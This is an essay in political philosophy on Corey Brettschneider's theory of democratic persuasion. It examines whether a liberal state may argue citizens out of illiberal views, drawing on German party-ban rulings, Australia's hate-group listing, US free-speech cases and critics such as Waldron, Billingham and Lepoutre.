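# Democratic persuasion: when a liberal state may argue citizens out of illiberal views

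## What problem is state persuasion meant to solve?

Democratic persuasion is a theory in political philosophy about how a liberal state should respond when some of its citizens reject the equality of others. The political scientist Corey Brettschneider argued in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010) that the state should protect the right to express such views but also use its own speech, teaching and spending to win people away from them. He expanded the article into a book with the same title in 2012. The theory concerns *illiberal views*, which deny some citizens *free and equal citizenship*, the ideal that every citizen has the same standing and the same basic rights. Whether a view is illiberal depends on its content, not its tone, so even a polite pamphlet that proposes taking the vote away from Muslims is illiberal.

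Germany's National Democratic Party (NPD) campaigned for views of this kind within the law. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the party, and in January 2017 the court unanimously refused. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community". Its programme would have stripped foreigners, migrants and religious and other minorities of most of their rights. The court also found that the party worked systematically towards that end. But it held that a party ban is not a means of prohibiting views or an ideology. A ban also requires strong signs that the party might succeed, and the NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, one seat in the European Parliament and no lasting presence in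 any state parliament in more than fifty years.

The party could therefore carry on, and officials still had to decide whether to ignore it as too weak to deserve a reply or to answer it. Both chambers and the federal government later applied for a sanction short of a ban, cutting off the party's public money, and the court agreed to do so for six years, as it reported in *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*. Under the 2017 test, a ban becomes possible only if a party is strong enough, so deciding how to treat a party becomes more pressing as it grows. By December 2026, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), Germans were debating a ban on the far larger Alternative for Germany (AfD). Brettschneider takes up the separate question of what the state should say about a party's ideas, whether or not it may ban the party.

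### The paradox of rights

Liberal states commonly justify freedom of speech, association and conscience by appealing to the free and equal status of every citizen. Those freedoms protect everyone's political opinions, including the opinion that some citizens should not have that status. If protecting an opinion also obliges the state to stay neutral about it, the state cannot reply to people who use their rights to attack the status that justifies those rights. Brettschneider calls this the "paradox of rights".

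The paradox gives rise to two complaints. The first is that a state that protects racist speech and then says nothing can seem complicit. The second is that enemies of democracy may use its freedoms to destroy it, as happened in Weimar Germany. Karl Loewenstein, the theorist of "militant democracy", feared this and was willing to restrict these enemies' rights to speak, associate and take part in elections. One complaint can apply without the other. The court judged that the NPD did not threaten the constitution, yet a German citizen of Turkish descent could still reasonably ask whether her state had any view on what the party said about her.

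Brettschneider's *Averting Two Dystopias* (2012), the introduction to his book, answers two arguments that there is no paradox. The first is that illiberal groups reject a different kind of equality from the kind that grounds rights. Brettschneider agrees that this is true of many beliefs, since a person may defend large differences in income, or hold an inegalitarian theology, without denying anyone's rights as a citizen. But he argues that the Ku Klux Klan opposes the same equality that grounds its own right to speak. The second argument, from Loewenstein, is that fascism is a tactic and not a set of ideas, so banning it does not restrict speech. Brettschneider answers that fascists also write books and give speeches, and that these express political views, however vile. Both answers seem right to me as far as they go, but the first leaves open where to draw the line between beliefs that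 deny citizenship and beliefs that merely rank people in some other way.

### Protect the speech, or prohibit it

Brettschneider calls those who would protect illiberal views from punishment and keep the state from taking sides *neutralists*. They defend this protection out of respect for citizens' own judgment. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn compared democracy to a town meeting. The moderator may cut off a speaker who runs over time or strays from the topic, but a moderator who silences people for their opinions stops the meeting from making its own decision. Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher, added that a majority decision is fair only if everyone has had a fair chance to voice opinions, even prejudices. People need that chance both to influence others and to confirm their standing as responsible agents in what the community does.

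Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from John Rawls, who attributed *two moral powers* to every citizen. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, used in judging whether a tax law is fair. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, used in taking up a faith or leaving one. On Brettschneider's reading, a ban on Nazi opinions fails to respect these powers even in people who would never become Nazis, because it keeps them from freely deciding to reject Nazism. They might well reach the same conclusions without ever hearing a Nazi speak, but his objection would still apply, because the state would have treated them as unfit to decide.

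These arguments oppose bans, but they do not by themselves require the state to stay silent. They leave open whether Meiklejohn's moderator may also join the debate. The case for silence draws instead on a fear that a state with official values will have too much power over its citizens, and on the idea that a state should endorse no values. Even Dworkin is hard to classify as a neutralist. Brettschneider's article names him as an example, but the book's introduction places his later work among theories that would have the state promote an ideal of the good life.

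*Prohibitionists* start from the harm to the people whom the speech attacks. Jeremy Waldron, the best-known recent defender of this position, treats hate speech as group libel. Ordinary libel law protects one person's reputation, and Waldron extends the idea to the basic social standing of a whole group. On his account, a poster declaring that Muslims do not belong here harms them mainly by damaging their assurance that their neighbours accept them as equal members of society, rather than by hurting their feelings. Many democracies have laws in this spirit. Canada makes it a crime to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group in public, and its Supreme Court upheld the conviction of James Keegstra, a teacher who had taught his pupils that Jews invented the Holocaust to gain sympathy. Dutch prosecutors tried a sitting member of parliament, Geert Wilders, for inciting hatred against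 Muslims, but the court acquitted him.

Australia recently went from condemning a neo-Nazi group to banning it. In November 2025 about 60 members of the National Socialist Network rallied outside the New South Wales parliament with police approval, and SBS News broadcast the state premier condemning the rally as shameful. After a terrorist attack at Bondi, the federal parliament passed a law in January 2026 that lets the government list "prohibited hate groups". In May the government listed the network under its new name, White Australia. Home affairs minister Tony Burke (2026), in *‘White Australia' listed as a prohibited hate group*, announced that joining, funding, supporting or recruiting for the group was now a crime. In J-Wire's *Neo-Nazi group White Australia banned*, he conceded that bigots would keep their "horrific ideologies" despite the ban, and said its purpose was to stop them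 organising.

In *White Australia Party loses injunction bid against Commonwealth Hate Group Listing* (2026), the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties objected that the minister can act without a court finding that a member incited hatred. The offences carry 7 to 15 years in prison, and the council warned that they could apply to the 1,778 people who had endorsed the group's registration as a political party. It would rather see such views lose in debate and at elections. In its own challenge, *White Australia Party Inc. & Anor v. The Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), the party asks the High Court whether the law impermissibly burdens freedom of political communication.

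### Two dystopias and a third option

Brettschneider illustrates the danger of each camp's position by imagining the society that camp would have most trouble preventing. In the *Hateful Society*, the state keeps every liberal right in law and punishes violence and direct threats, but it must stay neutral and so may not criticise anyone's opinions. Lenders turn away minority applicants, employers pass over minority workers, and officials neglect the laws against discrimination. Families teach their daughters that they are worth less than their brothers. Women and minorities may still vote and speak, but the contempt around them discourages them from doing so, which Brettschneider calls "silencing".

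In the *Invasive State*, police vehicles patrol constantly and prosecutors charge people over conversations in their own homes. Brettschneider points out that the rulers of such a place might just as well be enforcing equality, though liberals usually picture them as fascists. Liberals would then recoil from the method despite sharing the aim.

No actual democracy matches either picture. The Canadian offence covers public communication but not talk at home. Much of what is wrong in the Hateful Society, such as the refused loans, is discriminatory conduct, which a state could punish without commenting on anyone's beliefs. Still, the two pictures expose a gap in each position. A neutralist has no public remedy for the spread of contempt itself, only for the unlawful acts that follow from it. A prohibitionist who justifies bans by the value of equality needs some other principle to limit them.

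Brettschneider thinks the camps are stuck because both ask only whether the state should coerce. He distinguishes coercive power from expressive power. The state uses *coercive power* when it threatens people with a sanction, such as a fine for handing out a racist leaflet, in order to prohibit an action, an expression or a belief. He adapts this definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The state uses *expressive power* when it tries to influence people's beliefs without such a threat, for instance through a public holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. or a school lesson on the civil rights movement. John Locke drew a similar line in the seventeenth century, when he allowed the magistrate to reason with people in error, as any good man might, but not to penalize them.

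Using that distinction, Brettschneider rejects the paradox's step from protecting a view to staying neutral about it. He argues that the state should leave the NPD's members free to speak and should also tell them, and everyone listening, why they are wrong. He calls a democracy that does both a *value democracy*. It may not coerce people into changing their opinions, and it may argue only against opinions that conflict with free and equal citizenship.

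The philosopher Virginia Held's review of Brettschneider's book, which shares the book's title, *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, places his proposal in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to answer bad speech with better speech. Brettschneider wants the state to answer it too. Held finds the theory fairly persuasive but complains that he says little about how a state would make itself heard over commercial media. She also doubts how he separates the state's expression from its coercion, since he counts refusing a subsidy as expression. The German decision to cut off Die Heimat's funding raises the same issue.

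Brettschneider concedes that persuasion might fail. He writes that in some historical circumstances a democracy might have to suspend itself to restore itself later, although he would treat any claim of such an emergency with great suspicion. He therefore keeps Loewenstein's hard choice as a last resort.

### Two kinds of neutrality

The proposal depends on distinguishing two principles that are both called neutrality. Under *viewpoint neutrality*, the state may not restrict speech because of the opinion it expresses. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to cross-burning, a traditional Ku Klux Klan ritual. A state may punish someone who burns a cross to intimidate particular people, because that is a threat. But the rule protects burning a cross at a rally without targeting any individual, because that expresses an opinion.

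*Liberal neutrality* is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another. A neutral government will not, for example, use public money to steer people towards monasteries or away from them. Above all, it will not promote a *comprehensive doctrine*, an account of how people should live in every part of their lives. Catholicism is one such doctrine, and so is Dworkin's secular ideal of making one's life a work of art. Brettschneider claims that free and equal citizenship is much narrower, because it covers only what people owe one another as members of a political community. For example, someone who always leaves a friend to pay for dinner may still be a good citizen, despite being a poor friend.

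A state can keep viewpoint neutrality while breaking liberal neutrality, or the reverse. Suppose a government punishes no opinions but pays for advertisements urging everyone to join the national church. It keeps viewpoint neutrality, because critics of the church remain free to speak, but it breaks liberal neutrality. A government that takes no side between religions or ways of life but jails people for advocating racial rule breaks viewpoint neutrality. It may well keep liberal neutrality, since a plan to strip minorities of the vote is a political programme rather than a theory of how to live well.

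Brettschneider accepts viewpoint neutrality as a limit on coercion but rejects *neutralism*, the broader doctrine that the state should promote no values. He argues that the right to free speech applies equally to all opinions, but that the reason for having that right is a commitment to freedom and equality, which is not neutral among opinions.

Rawls's idea of *public reason*, which requires the state to justify political power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, bears on whether a state may take sides against illiberal views. If a legislator defends Sunday closing by quoting scripture, the reason is one for believers only, but people of any faith can weigh the argument that workers need a shared day of rest. Rawls saw the Supreme Court as the model of this practice because it has to explain its decisions in terms open to everyone.

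In the technical sense used here, a *reasonable citizen* accepts fair cooperation among free and equal persons, and an *unreasonable citizen* rejects it. A believer who expects heretics to burn in hell but would defend their right to vote is reasonable, while a segregationist is unreasonable even if courteous and well-read. Without the restriction to reasonable citizens, the NPD would hold a veto over every law that rests on equal rights.

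A minister who denounces the NPD's programme in a speech does not breach viewpoint neutrality, because she silences nobody. She also respects liberal neutrality if she can defend equal citizenship with public reasons alone, but not if she has to rely on a comprehensive doctrine of her own.

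## Why might a liberal state be obliged to argue against illiberal views?

Brettschneider thinks that a liberal state not only may answer a party like the NPD but has to. If the German government protected the party's rallies and never commented on its programme, it would on his view be neglecting a duty. He derives the duty from a much older idea, that law must be public to be legitimate. The argument runs in six steps:

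1. Free speech rests on respect for citizens as free and equal. The state protects every political opinion because each citizen is entitled to make up her own mind.
2. Legitimate law must be public. A government that punishes people under a secret law wrongs them, because they could not have known what it forbade.
3. The reasons for rights must be public too. Citizens should know what their rights are, and also why they have them.
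4. Protected speech can contradict those reasons, as when a racist uses his freedom to argue that other people should have none.
5. When it does, people may mistake the state's protection for indifference or even approval.
6. So the state must explain that it protects the speech without approving of it, and why the speech conflicts with the reasons for protecting it.

The argument depends mostly on the step from requiring laws to be public to requiring the reasons for them to be public. A secret law wrongs people because they can break it without knowing. That reason does not apply to an unexplained right, since a woman can vote all her life without hearing why she is entitled to. The better defence of the step is that citizens also help to make the law. A legislator who does not know why the constitution protects racist leaflets may well vote to ban them. Brettschneider therefore counts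 everyone who might take part in lawmaking, including voters, among the audience for a court's reasons.

Explaining a right is different from persuading people to accept its basis. A tax office has to publish the tax code, and perhaps ought to say what the money is for, but it has done its job even if every taxpayer still resents it. Brettschneider wants the state to change minds as well, and publicity alone does not establish a duty to do so.

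### Rights that protect their own opponents

The state's reasons for protecting free speech can be harder to see than its reasons for protecting many other rights. When a public school takes down a cross from a classroom wall, it honours citizens' right against an official religion by no longer endorsing one, so anyone who sees the bare wall can work out the reason. The legal theorists Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes explain such cases by what the state expresses, so on their account the cross was wrong even if every pupil ignored it, because it marked the state as Christian. But an onlooker who applied the same reasoning to police protecting a Klan rally would conclude that the state had nothing against the Klan. Brettschneider calls free speech rights "inverted" in cases like the rally, because the state is protecting speech that attacks the reasons for protecting it.

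He works through *Virginia v. Black*, in which the Supreme Court protected cross-burning at a rally that targeted no particular person. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the ritual is sometimes "a statement of ideology, a symbol of group solidarity". That ideology denies that Black Americans are equal citizens, yet the Klansman has a right to express it because he is an equal citizen himself. Someone who knew only that the Court had protected the rally could easily miss this conflict.

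Brettschneider thinks such a ruling has at least two audiences. The Court should show legislators why a ban on the opinion would itself violate free and equal citizenship, and show Klan members that it protects their speech for reasons that contradict what they believe. Rawls saw the Court as a model of public reason, and Brettschneider adds that it should also teach the public the arguments behind rights. In the words he quotes, O'Connor does only part of this, explaining why cross-burning can be an opinion but not why the opinion is wrong. Brettschneider also concedes that few Klan members follow the finer points of First Amendment doctrine, so other officials have to make the same case in speeches and schools.

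How bluntly the state should argue depends on whom it is answering. Many people hold one discriminatory opinion but are otherwise democratic in their views. Brettschneider thinks the state should criticise that opinion without condemning the person, and that sometimes it need only explain in general terms why everyone has equal rights. But he thinks it should condemn the Klan outright, because the group's whole purpose is to oppose political equality. Its founders set out in the nineteenth century to defeat the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

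### When private beliefs become a public matter

Brettschneider relies on a principle of *public relevance* to extend the state's role from explaining rights to changing minds. In his book, he holds that what people believe and do at home or in private associations becomes publicly relevant when it clashes with the equal standing of citizens. Privacy still protects people from coercion, but it does not put their beliefs beyond public criticism. For example, parents who forbid their daughter to learn to read are making a family decision that also damages her chances of ever acting as an equal citizen. The principle also excludes many private matters. Brettschneider thinks that when the Senate considered Clarence Thomas for the Supreme Court, senators could properly ask about sexual harassment, which bears on whether a judge regards women as equals, but not about how many consenting partners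 a nominee had had.

Bennett (2017), in *Expression, Freedom of Speech and the State*, discusses a harder example from Brettschneider's book, a Manitoba court case about parents who raised their child to believe a far-right ideology. Brettschneider would not remove the child, because he thinks that would violate the parents' freedom of speech, but he denies that privacy protects them from the state's arguments. Bennett objects that a child is not an ordinary member of the audience, because her parents are shaping the abilities she needs to judge what they tell her. If they are harming her capacity to become a free and equal citizen, arguing with them may not be enough.

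Citizens have a role too, which Brettschneider calls *reflective revision*. They should examine their beliefs and change any that conflict with free and equal citizenship. They do this from within their own outlooks. A father who thinks only sons need schooling might give up the idea because his own scripture teaches that God values every soul alike, without the state having to supply the theology. Citizens may also need to reconsider their membership of groups. A member of a club that excludes Black people has a legal right to stay, but Brettschneider thinks he has a duty to leave if the club refuses to change.

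Together these ideas fill much of the gap between explaining and persuading. If citizens already owe it to one another to give up certain beliefs, a state that gives them reasons to do so asks nothing more of them.

Even if someone should question citizens' illiberal views, the state may not be the right one to do it. In *Corey Brettschneider on Free Speech*, a 2022 podcast interview, the political scientist Mounk compared the persuading state to a pharmacist who wants to know why a customer is not wearing a headscarf. The pharmacist may be sincere and even have good arguments, but judging the customer's life is not her job. Brettschneider agreed that government has no business advising people on whether to marry or whom to sleep with. He replied that the Klan's opinions are different because the Klan opposes self-government, and that giving someone reasons respects their autonomy. He added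 that the harder the case, the more officials should listen rather than condemn. This seems a fair answer to Mounk about the Klan, but it is weaker for a father who keeps his daughter from school and doesn't want to overthrow anything.

In *Liberty, Equality, and State Responsibilities*, the legal scholar West (2014) is largely sympathetic to the project but doubts that reflective revision suits the people it is meant for. She points out that much hate speech comes from hatred rather than doctrine. A teenager who torments a gay classmate online may hold no theory of sexual inequality that an official could refute. She also doubts that everyone with such beliefs is morally bound to listen to the state's case against them. Her point about hatred limits what persuasion can achieve. Her doubt about listening is less damaging, because Brettschneider leaves people legally free to reject everything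 the state tells them, and the duty to revise their beliefs is one they owe to their fellow citizens.

### Four reasons for the duty

Brettschneider and his commentators give several reasons why it should matter to the state whether people accept the basis of their own rights, and some are much better than others.

In the interview with Mounk, Brettschneider said that a government that protects hate speech and says nothing about it "is complicit in it". This is the reason he states most forcefully, and the one his critics have weakened most. The political theorist Billingham (2019), in *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech*, notes that Brettschneider moves between two claims, that a silent state *is* complicit and that people will *see* it as complicit. If protecting an opinion made the state complicit in it, the state would be complicit in every opinion it protects, including those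 of both pacifists and warmongers. Billingham also finds no evidence that people see a silent state as complicit, since they know that it protects everyone's speech. He reports that Koppelman (2014), in *You're All Individuals*, also dismisses the argument from appearances.

In a weaker sense, complicity could mean only that the state contributes causally to the speech by allowing it. Billingham answers that not every such contribution is wrong. A state that argues with the Klan still knowingly allows it to speak, so arguing would not remove the complicity. Bennett adds that a state which tolerates a view without endorsing it looks complicit only if it failed in a duty to act against that view. That makes the argument circular, because complicity was supposed to show that there was such a duty.

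Billingham allows that if people did mistake protection for approval, the state could correct them by explaining why it protects everyone. That is a modest form of what Brettschneider asks for, though it requires a general explanation and not a campaign against particular opinions. People can also draw conclusions from the state's silence when it is selective. If ministers condemned every racist march but never mentioned attacks on women's equality, women could reasonably draw a conclusion from that.

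The state may have to argue against illiberal views because, left unanswered, they make some citizens less than equal. Billingham quotes the philosopher David Archard's warning against confusing speech that endorses inequality with speech that brings it about. A pamphlet calling for Muslims to lose the vote does not take away anyone's vote. Waldron would reply that it still destroys Muslims' assurance that others accept them as equals. Billingham argues that even if Waldron is right, this covers only hate speech in the ordinary sense, while Brettschneider's target is much wider and includes religious associations that exclude certain people from membership or office. People whom a private association excludes still have the same vote and legal rights.

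So this reason still holds, but mainly for public attacks on a group's place in society, and it gets stronger with the size and standing of the attacker. It hardly applies to opinions that people keep within the family. Its great advantage is that the state can succeed without converting anyone. A German citizen of Turkish descent may feel more secure after hearing the chancellor reject the NPD's programme, even if no NPD member changes his mind.

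One reason is stability, since a democracy needs enough people who want to keep it. Brettschneider told Mounk that if free speech produced a culture in which anti-democratic groups undermined democratic ideas, that would count against democracy itself. The state therefore has to protect all viewpoints while ensuring that some do not win. Rawls used *containment* to mean stopping unreasonable views from gaining enough influence to overturn just institutions. But the stability reason depends on how strong those views are. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the NPD too weak to endanger anything, so stability gave the government little reason to argue with it, but would give it more reason to argue with a party close to winning power. The stability reason also depends on whether persuasion works. Bennett takes prevention to be Brettschneider's main purpose and is puzzled that he offers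 no evidence that persuasion achieves it, given how often official advice on healthy living fails.

**Congruence and legitimacy.** After setting aside complicity and harm, Billingham thinks the theory has to rest directly on a duty to create *congruence*, which means bringing citizens' beliefs and associations into line with liberal values. He thinks this duty is more limited than Brettschneider supposes. The separate argument about publicity concerns legitimacy. A state owes its reasons to everyone it coerces, including the Klansman, whether or not he is dangerous or likely to listen. Giving those reasons commits the state to some criticism of the Klan, because it cannot honestly explain that rights rest on equal citizenship while pretending that the Klan's programme is compatible with it.

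Congruence is more demanding because it makes agreement the goal. Legitimacy can support an honest attempt to convince citizens, but it cannot require that everyone actually agree, because the right to reject equality would be pointless if the state lost its authority whenever someone used that right.

West gives a reason to stress the word "honest". She warns of a "Hypocritical State" that talks about equality to distract people from what it is doing. American officials, she writes, praise the dignity and rights of criminal defendants while running a prison system that holds more people per capita than those of some dictatorships. Her complaint is about bad faith, but it also bears on the publicity argument. If the state must publish the reasons on which it acts, a government that professes equal citizenship but acts for other reasons has not met that requirement.

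These arguments therefore support a narrower duty than Brettschneider's. Legitimacy gives the state a reason to explain the basis of equal rights to everyone, and the need to keep equal status secure gives it a reason to answer public attacks on particular groups. Concern for stability makes answering more urgent when the attackers are strong. None of these arguments gives the state much reason to seek out illiberal opinions that people keep to themselves.

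### Can state speech replace a ban?

A prohibitionist may accept all this and still think speech is too weak a response. Charles Lawrence, a critical race theorist, agrees with Brettschneider that the state must condemn racist groups, but he wants it to do so through the criminal law. He argues that all state action expresses values. When the state desegregated lunch counters and refused to allow signs excluding Black customers, it showed its support for equal citizenship, and prosecuting hate groups would do the same. Brettschneider accepts that a law against murder expresses condemnation of murder, but he denies that leaving something legal expresses support for it. In his view, the state leaves the Klan's speech legal out of respect for citizens' freedom, and it can explain this to the public.

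Bennett makes Lawrence's idea harder to dismiss. He imagines a law that bans publishing slogans calling for a whites-only country and sets a brief period of community service as the penalty. The law is meant to condemn the slogans, not to stop anyone from holding the view. Brettschneider objects to bans mainly because they try to stop people from deciding for themselves what to think, and it is not obvious that this law does that. Bennett argues that Brettschneider needs a separate argument against such a law, though he does not claim that it would be justified.

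The other prohibitionist worry is that words cannot repair the damage. Lepoutre takes this worry seriously in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, where he calls his position a "pessimistic" defence of *counterspeech*, meaning speech that aims to reduce the harm or influence of other speech. He accepts Waldron's view that a public racist statement is itself an attack on assurance, as well as a cause of its later loss. He also grants that the targets' dignity may outweigh the speaker's freedom. But he thinks a ban does more harm than Waldron admits, especially when it falls on poor and disaffected people who already feel that nobody listens to them. If the state could protect the targets without doing that harm, it should.

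The state should not leave the targets of hate speech to answer it themselves. That would be unfair to them, they seldom reply on the spot, and they lack the authority to speak for the country. If a poster claims that the country does not want Muslims, a minister canontradict it on the country's behalf in a way that a Muslim citizen cannot. Lepoutre's example is Christiane Taubira, then the French justice minister, answering the Front National senator David Rachline in the Senate in 2015. Rachline had attacked her for advocating humane treatment of criminals. She replied that his political family always looked for scapegoats, and that the government would fight to keep it from power. Most of the chamber stood to applaud. A ban might have kept Rachline's ideas out of the debate, but her reply let everyone see how isolated they were.

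The example is not quite clear-cut. France also has hate speech laws, as Lepoutre acknowledges, so Taubira was not relying on speech alone, as an American official would have to. She was also a politician attacking a rival party, so a viewer might reasonably have wondered whether she spoke for the republic or for her own party.

Waldron finds the idea of official billboards proclaiming justice "creepy". Lepoutre asks whether anyone feels that way about the anti-racism banners at football matches. The philosopher Rae Langton raises a better objection, which is that much degrading speech works by implication. Someone who remarks that "even" members of a certain minority would take a job has implied that they are lazy, and listeners tend to absorb the assumption unless somebody challenges it. Lepoutre argues that objections of this sort count even more heavily against bans, which seems right,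 at least in this case. A minister who hears the remark can point out what it implies, while a prosecutor would have to prove the implication in court, under a statute that specified in advance what was banned.

Many defenders of bans now put less weight on stopping speech and more on the message a law sends. In a later article, *Hate Speech Laws*, Lepoutre (2020) answers them with a dilemma. If the message is condemnation, officials can send it without punishing anyone. Other messages may require a ban. A ban might reassure minorities, for instance, by keeping racist posters off the streets. But it does so only if people obey it, so the argument still depends on deterrence. Evidence that bans deter hate speech is scarce. Victims often do not report it, and countries are hard to compare because they define it differently and differ in many other ways. Lepoutre cites research from Australia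 that found hardly any fall in hate speech after hate speech laws were introduced. Prejudice in newspaper opinion pages did become more moderate in tone, but the writers may only have learned to express it in coded language.

Supporters of hate speech laws have replied that a ban can convey something a speech cannot, namely that this harm is serious enough to override the state's ordinary commitment to free expression. They add that a benefit still counts if it depends on deterrence, just as a school reform that improves results deserves some credit for the confidence pupils gain from those results. They also point out that many countries punish the vilification of racial and religious groups but not of women, and that a minister's speech may not cancel the impression this omission gives. Britain's Racial and Religious Hatred Act of 2006 is one of their examples of a law that works as a public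 statement. Parliament passed it during an argument about Islam after the September 11 attacks, and vigorous criticism of Islam has continued since.

The reply shows that a ban is more than a speech with a penalty attached, but not that a state should enact one. Unlike a speech, a ban conveys that free expression must give way, and Brettschneider and the prohibitionists disagree about whether it should. A country that protects some groups and omits others could remove the insult by repealing its law as well as by extending it. Those who make the reply accept that coercion needs a stronger justification than persuasion, and that only evidence can settle which works better.

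Banning a group also doesn't free the state from having to argue against its views. When Australia outlawed the group White Australia, its home affairs minister admitted that the members would keep their beliefs. The government can imprison them for organising, but it still owes them, and the people they despise, an explanation of why those beliefs are wrong.

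## Does state persuasion breach liberal neutrality or public reason?

Suppose the German government posts every household a leaflet explaining why citizens of all origins and religions have the same rights, and why the NPD is wrong to deny it. Nobody has to read the leaflet, and the party remains free to print its own. Three people might still object on liberal grounds. One thinks a government should stay out of arguments between citizens. Another, a conservative believer, suspects that talk of equality is a cover for a secular way of life she rejects. The third, an NPD voter, objects that his taxes helped pay for the leaflet and that its arguments start from premises he doesn't hold.

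### Taking sides

A good argument for official silence is that when a state backs one moral outlook against another, it damages relations between citizens who have to go on living together, whichever outlook is right. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* compares the state to a marriage therapist whose clients disagree about money and how to raise their children. The therapist has probably decided privately which of them is right, but she doesn't say so, because siding with the wife would make the husband feel ganged up on and harm the marriage.

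The essay officially applies neutrality only to coercion, and it treats "In God We Trust" on American coins as harmless. But the therapist in the comparison coerces nobody and can only talk, so if the comparison works at all, it also counts against official speech.

But it does not count against every kind of official speech. The therapist can keep quiet about money because she already firmly believes that both partners matter. If the husband announced that his wife had no right to speak in the sessions, a therapist who stayed neutral would be failing at her job. The Liberal Currents essay accepts something similar for the state, since it bases neutrality on the moral value of respectful relationships and places Nazi views out of bounds.

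It is also hard for a state to stay completely silent. Brettschneider, drawing on Anderson and Pildes, argues that a public school can hardly avoid conveying some message. A history teacher who covers racial segregation has to present it either as a wrong or as one side of a debate, and pupils will learn something about the state's view either way. Even a government that declines to comment on the NPD therefore takes some position on whether citizens are equals when it runs schools.

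### Equal citizenship or a liberal way of life?

A state that has to take some side may still go too far. In *Ordered Liberty* (2013), the legal scholars James Fleming and Linda McClain want government to help people develop their capacities for self-government and in that sense live good lives. They call this "a mild form of perfectionism" (perfectionism is the view that the state should help people live well). On abortion, for example, they favour balanced counselling that makes a woman aware of a range of perspectives without steering her towards one choice. They still count themselves as political liberals because they would foster what people need to govern themselves without promoting any particular idea of the best life.

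In *State Speech and Political Liberalism* (2013), a review of their book and Brettschneider's, another legal scholar, Abner Greene, doubts that either theory is political in the sense its defenders intend. For Greene, a value is political in scope if the state applies it only to people's lives as citizens, and political in its grounds if people can accept it without first accepting a contested view of how to live. He thinks both theories mostly pass on scope but fail on grounds. Autonomy, open-mindedness and equality between men and women, as modern liberals understand them, belong to some views of the good life and clash with others, including some fundamentalist religious views and some secular views about raising children. Greene holds these values himself and would promote them in office, but he denies that a country commits itself to them simply by being a liberal democracy.

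Greene supports this with Rawls's discussion of religious sects that want to bring up their children apart from the modern world. Rawls wrote that the liberalism of Kant or Mill might require schools to teach autonomy and individuality as ideals for most of life, but that his own theory requires far less. Children should learn their constitutional rights, so that they know, for instance, that leaving their faith is not a crime. They should also become able to support themselves and cooperate with others, and acquire the political virtues that make them want to treat other people fairly.

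That passage is a bigger problem for Fleming and McClain than for Brettschneider, because Rawls leaves out autonomy as a personal ideal but includes equal standing as a citizen. A school can teach that a woman's vote counts as much as a man's without teaching girls to question their upbringing. Brettschneider comes closer to conflicting with Rawls when, as Greene reports, he denies that parents may keep their children from ideas fundamental to liberal democracy. On that basis he criticises the US Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) to let Amish parents withdraw their teenagers from school. Rawls's list would support telling an Amish girl that the law lets her leave her community, but not that a life of open choice is better than a life of obedience.

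Greene is right that people dispute these values, but that isn't enough to establish his conclusion. Political liberals promised only values that every reasonable person can share, and the NPD voter is not reasonable in their technical sense of the word.

### Religious beliefs about other people's religion

The distinction between political and comprehensive values is hardest to apply to religious citizens, because for many of them faith already settles political questions. In *A Transformative Theory of Religious Freedom*, Brettschneider (2010) discusses a case from Hialeah, Florida. The city banned animal sacrifice, a Santeria religious practice, but allowed people to kill animals in similar ways for other purposes. One councilman said he did not believe the Bible allowed such sacrifice, and the police chaplain called Santeria practices an abomination. The Supreme Court unanimously struck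 down the ban in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993).

Brettschneider uses Hialeah to argue against what he calls the "static" view of religious freedom, on which the state should avoid changing anyone's existing religious beliefs, even unintentionally. The Court could not avoid burdening somebody's religion. Upholding the ban would have burdened Santeria, and striking it down burdened Christians who believed they had a religious duty to stop the sacrifices.

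He derives a principle with two parts. The state must not restrict anyone's religion by law out of hostility to it, even when the hostility is itself religious, and it should condemn the beliefs that lead directly to such laws. A liberal state should therefore oppose the chaplain's call for the council not to permit the Santeria church to exist, but not his call for people to share the truth found in Jesus Christ, or the councilmen's belief in God.

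Brettschneider argues that because some illiberal beliefs are religious, a state that sets out to change them sometimes sets out to change a person's religion. He therefore rejects the defence that the state aims only at illiberal beliefs and that any change in someone's religion is a side effect. He adds that a religion can change without ending. Martin Luther King Jr. drew on Christian morality to argue for equal citizenship. Brettschneider also discusses a Hmong family whose religious values led them to refuse medical care for their daughter's epilepsy. Even if the state imposed treatment, he thinks, the community might come to accept it over time while remaining religious.

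A group's rules for its own members are harder to judge. Bob Jones University, an evangelical college in South Carolina, banned interracial dating on what it took to be biblical grounds. The ban alone might look like an internal matter, but the university also punished students who belonged to outside organisations that supported interracial marriage. Brettschneider argues that this made the policy an attack on a right that belongs to all citizens, and he admits that the case would have been harder without those punishments.

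The distinction between political and comprehensive values therefore still holds, but it protects religious citizens less than they might hope, because it limits only the reasons the state may give. Without taking a position on the Bible, an official can tell the Hialeah councilman that a free country lets other people worship as they choose. But the councilman does not treat politics and the Bible as separate subjects, so if she persuades him, he will have changed his mind about what God wants him to do. A state that promised never to disturb anyone's faith could not have decided the Hialeah case for either side.

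### Does a leaflet need a public justification?

The NPD voter's complaint is about what the state owes him. Rawls held that judges, elected politicians and citizens when they vote have a duty to give public reasons on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. He was worried about political power because it is coercive. A leaflet does not coerce anyone, so perhaps public reason does not apply to it.

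Greene takes roughly this view, arguing that regulation and persuasion need different grounds of legitimacy. In his account, a state that regulates should look for common ground and consider exemptions for people who cannot share it. A state that speaks or spends takes away nobody's liberty, so it may argue for whatever a majority believes to be true or good and let listeners make up their own minds. It may say it prefers childbirth to abortion, or that it supports a woman's right to choose. A public high school may teach sexual abstinence, sex education, both or neither. Different jurisdictions may argue for and against affirmative action. Brettschneider would rule out official persuasion on abortion, which he regards as a matter of comprehensive belief, and on affirmative action, because reasonable people disagree about what equal citizenship requires there. Greene prefers to see the American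 state as many small states, whose federal, state and local officials compete for citizens' allegiance.

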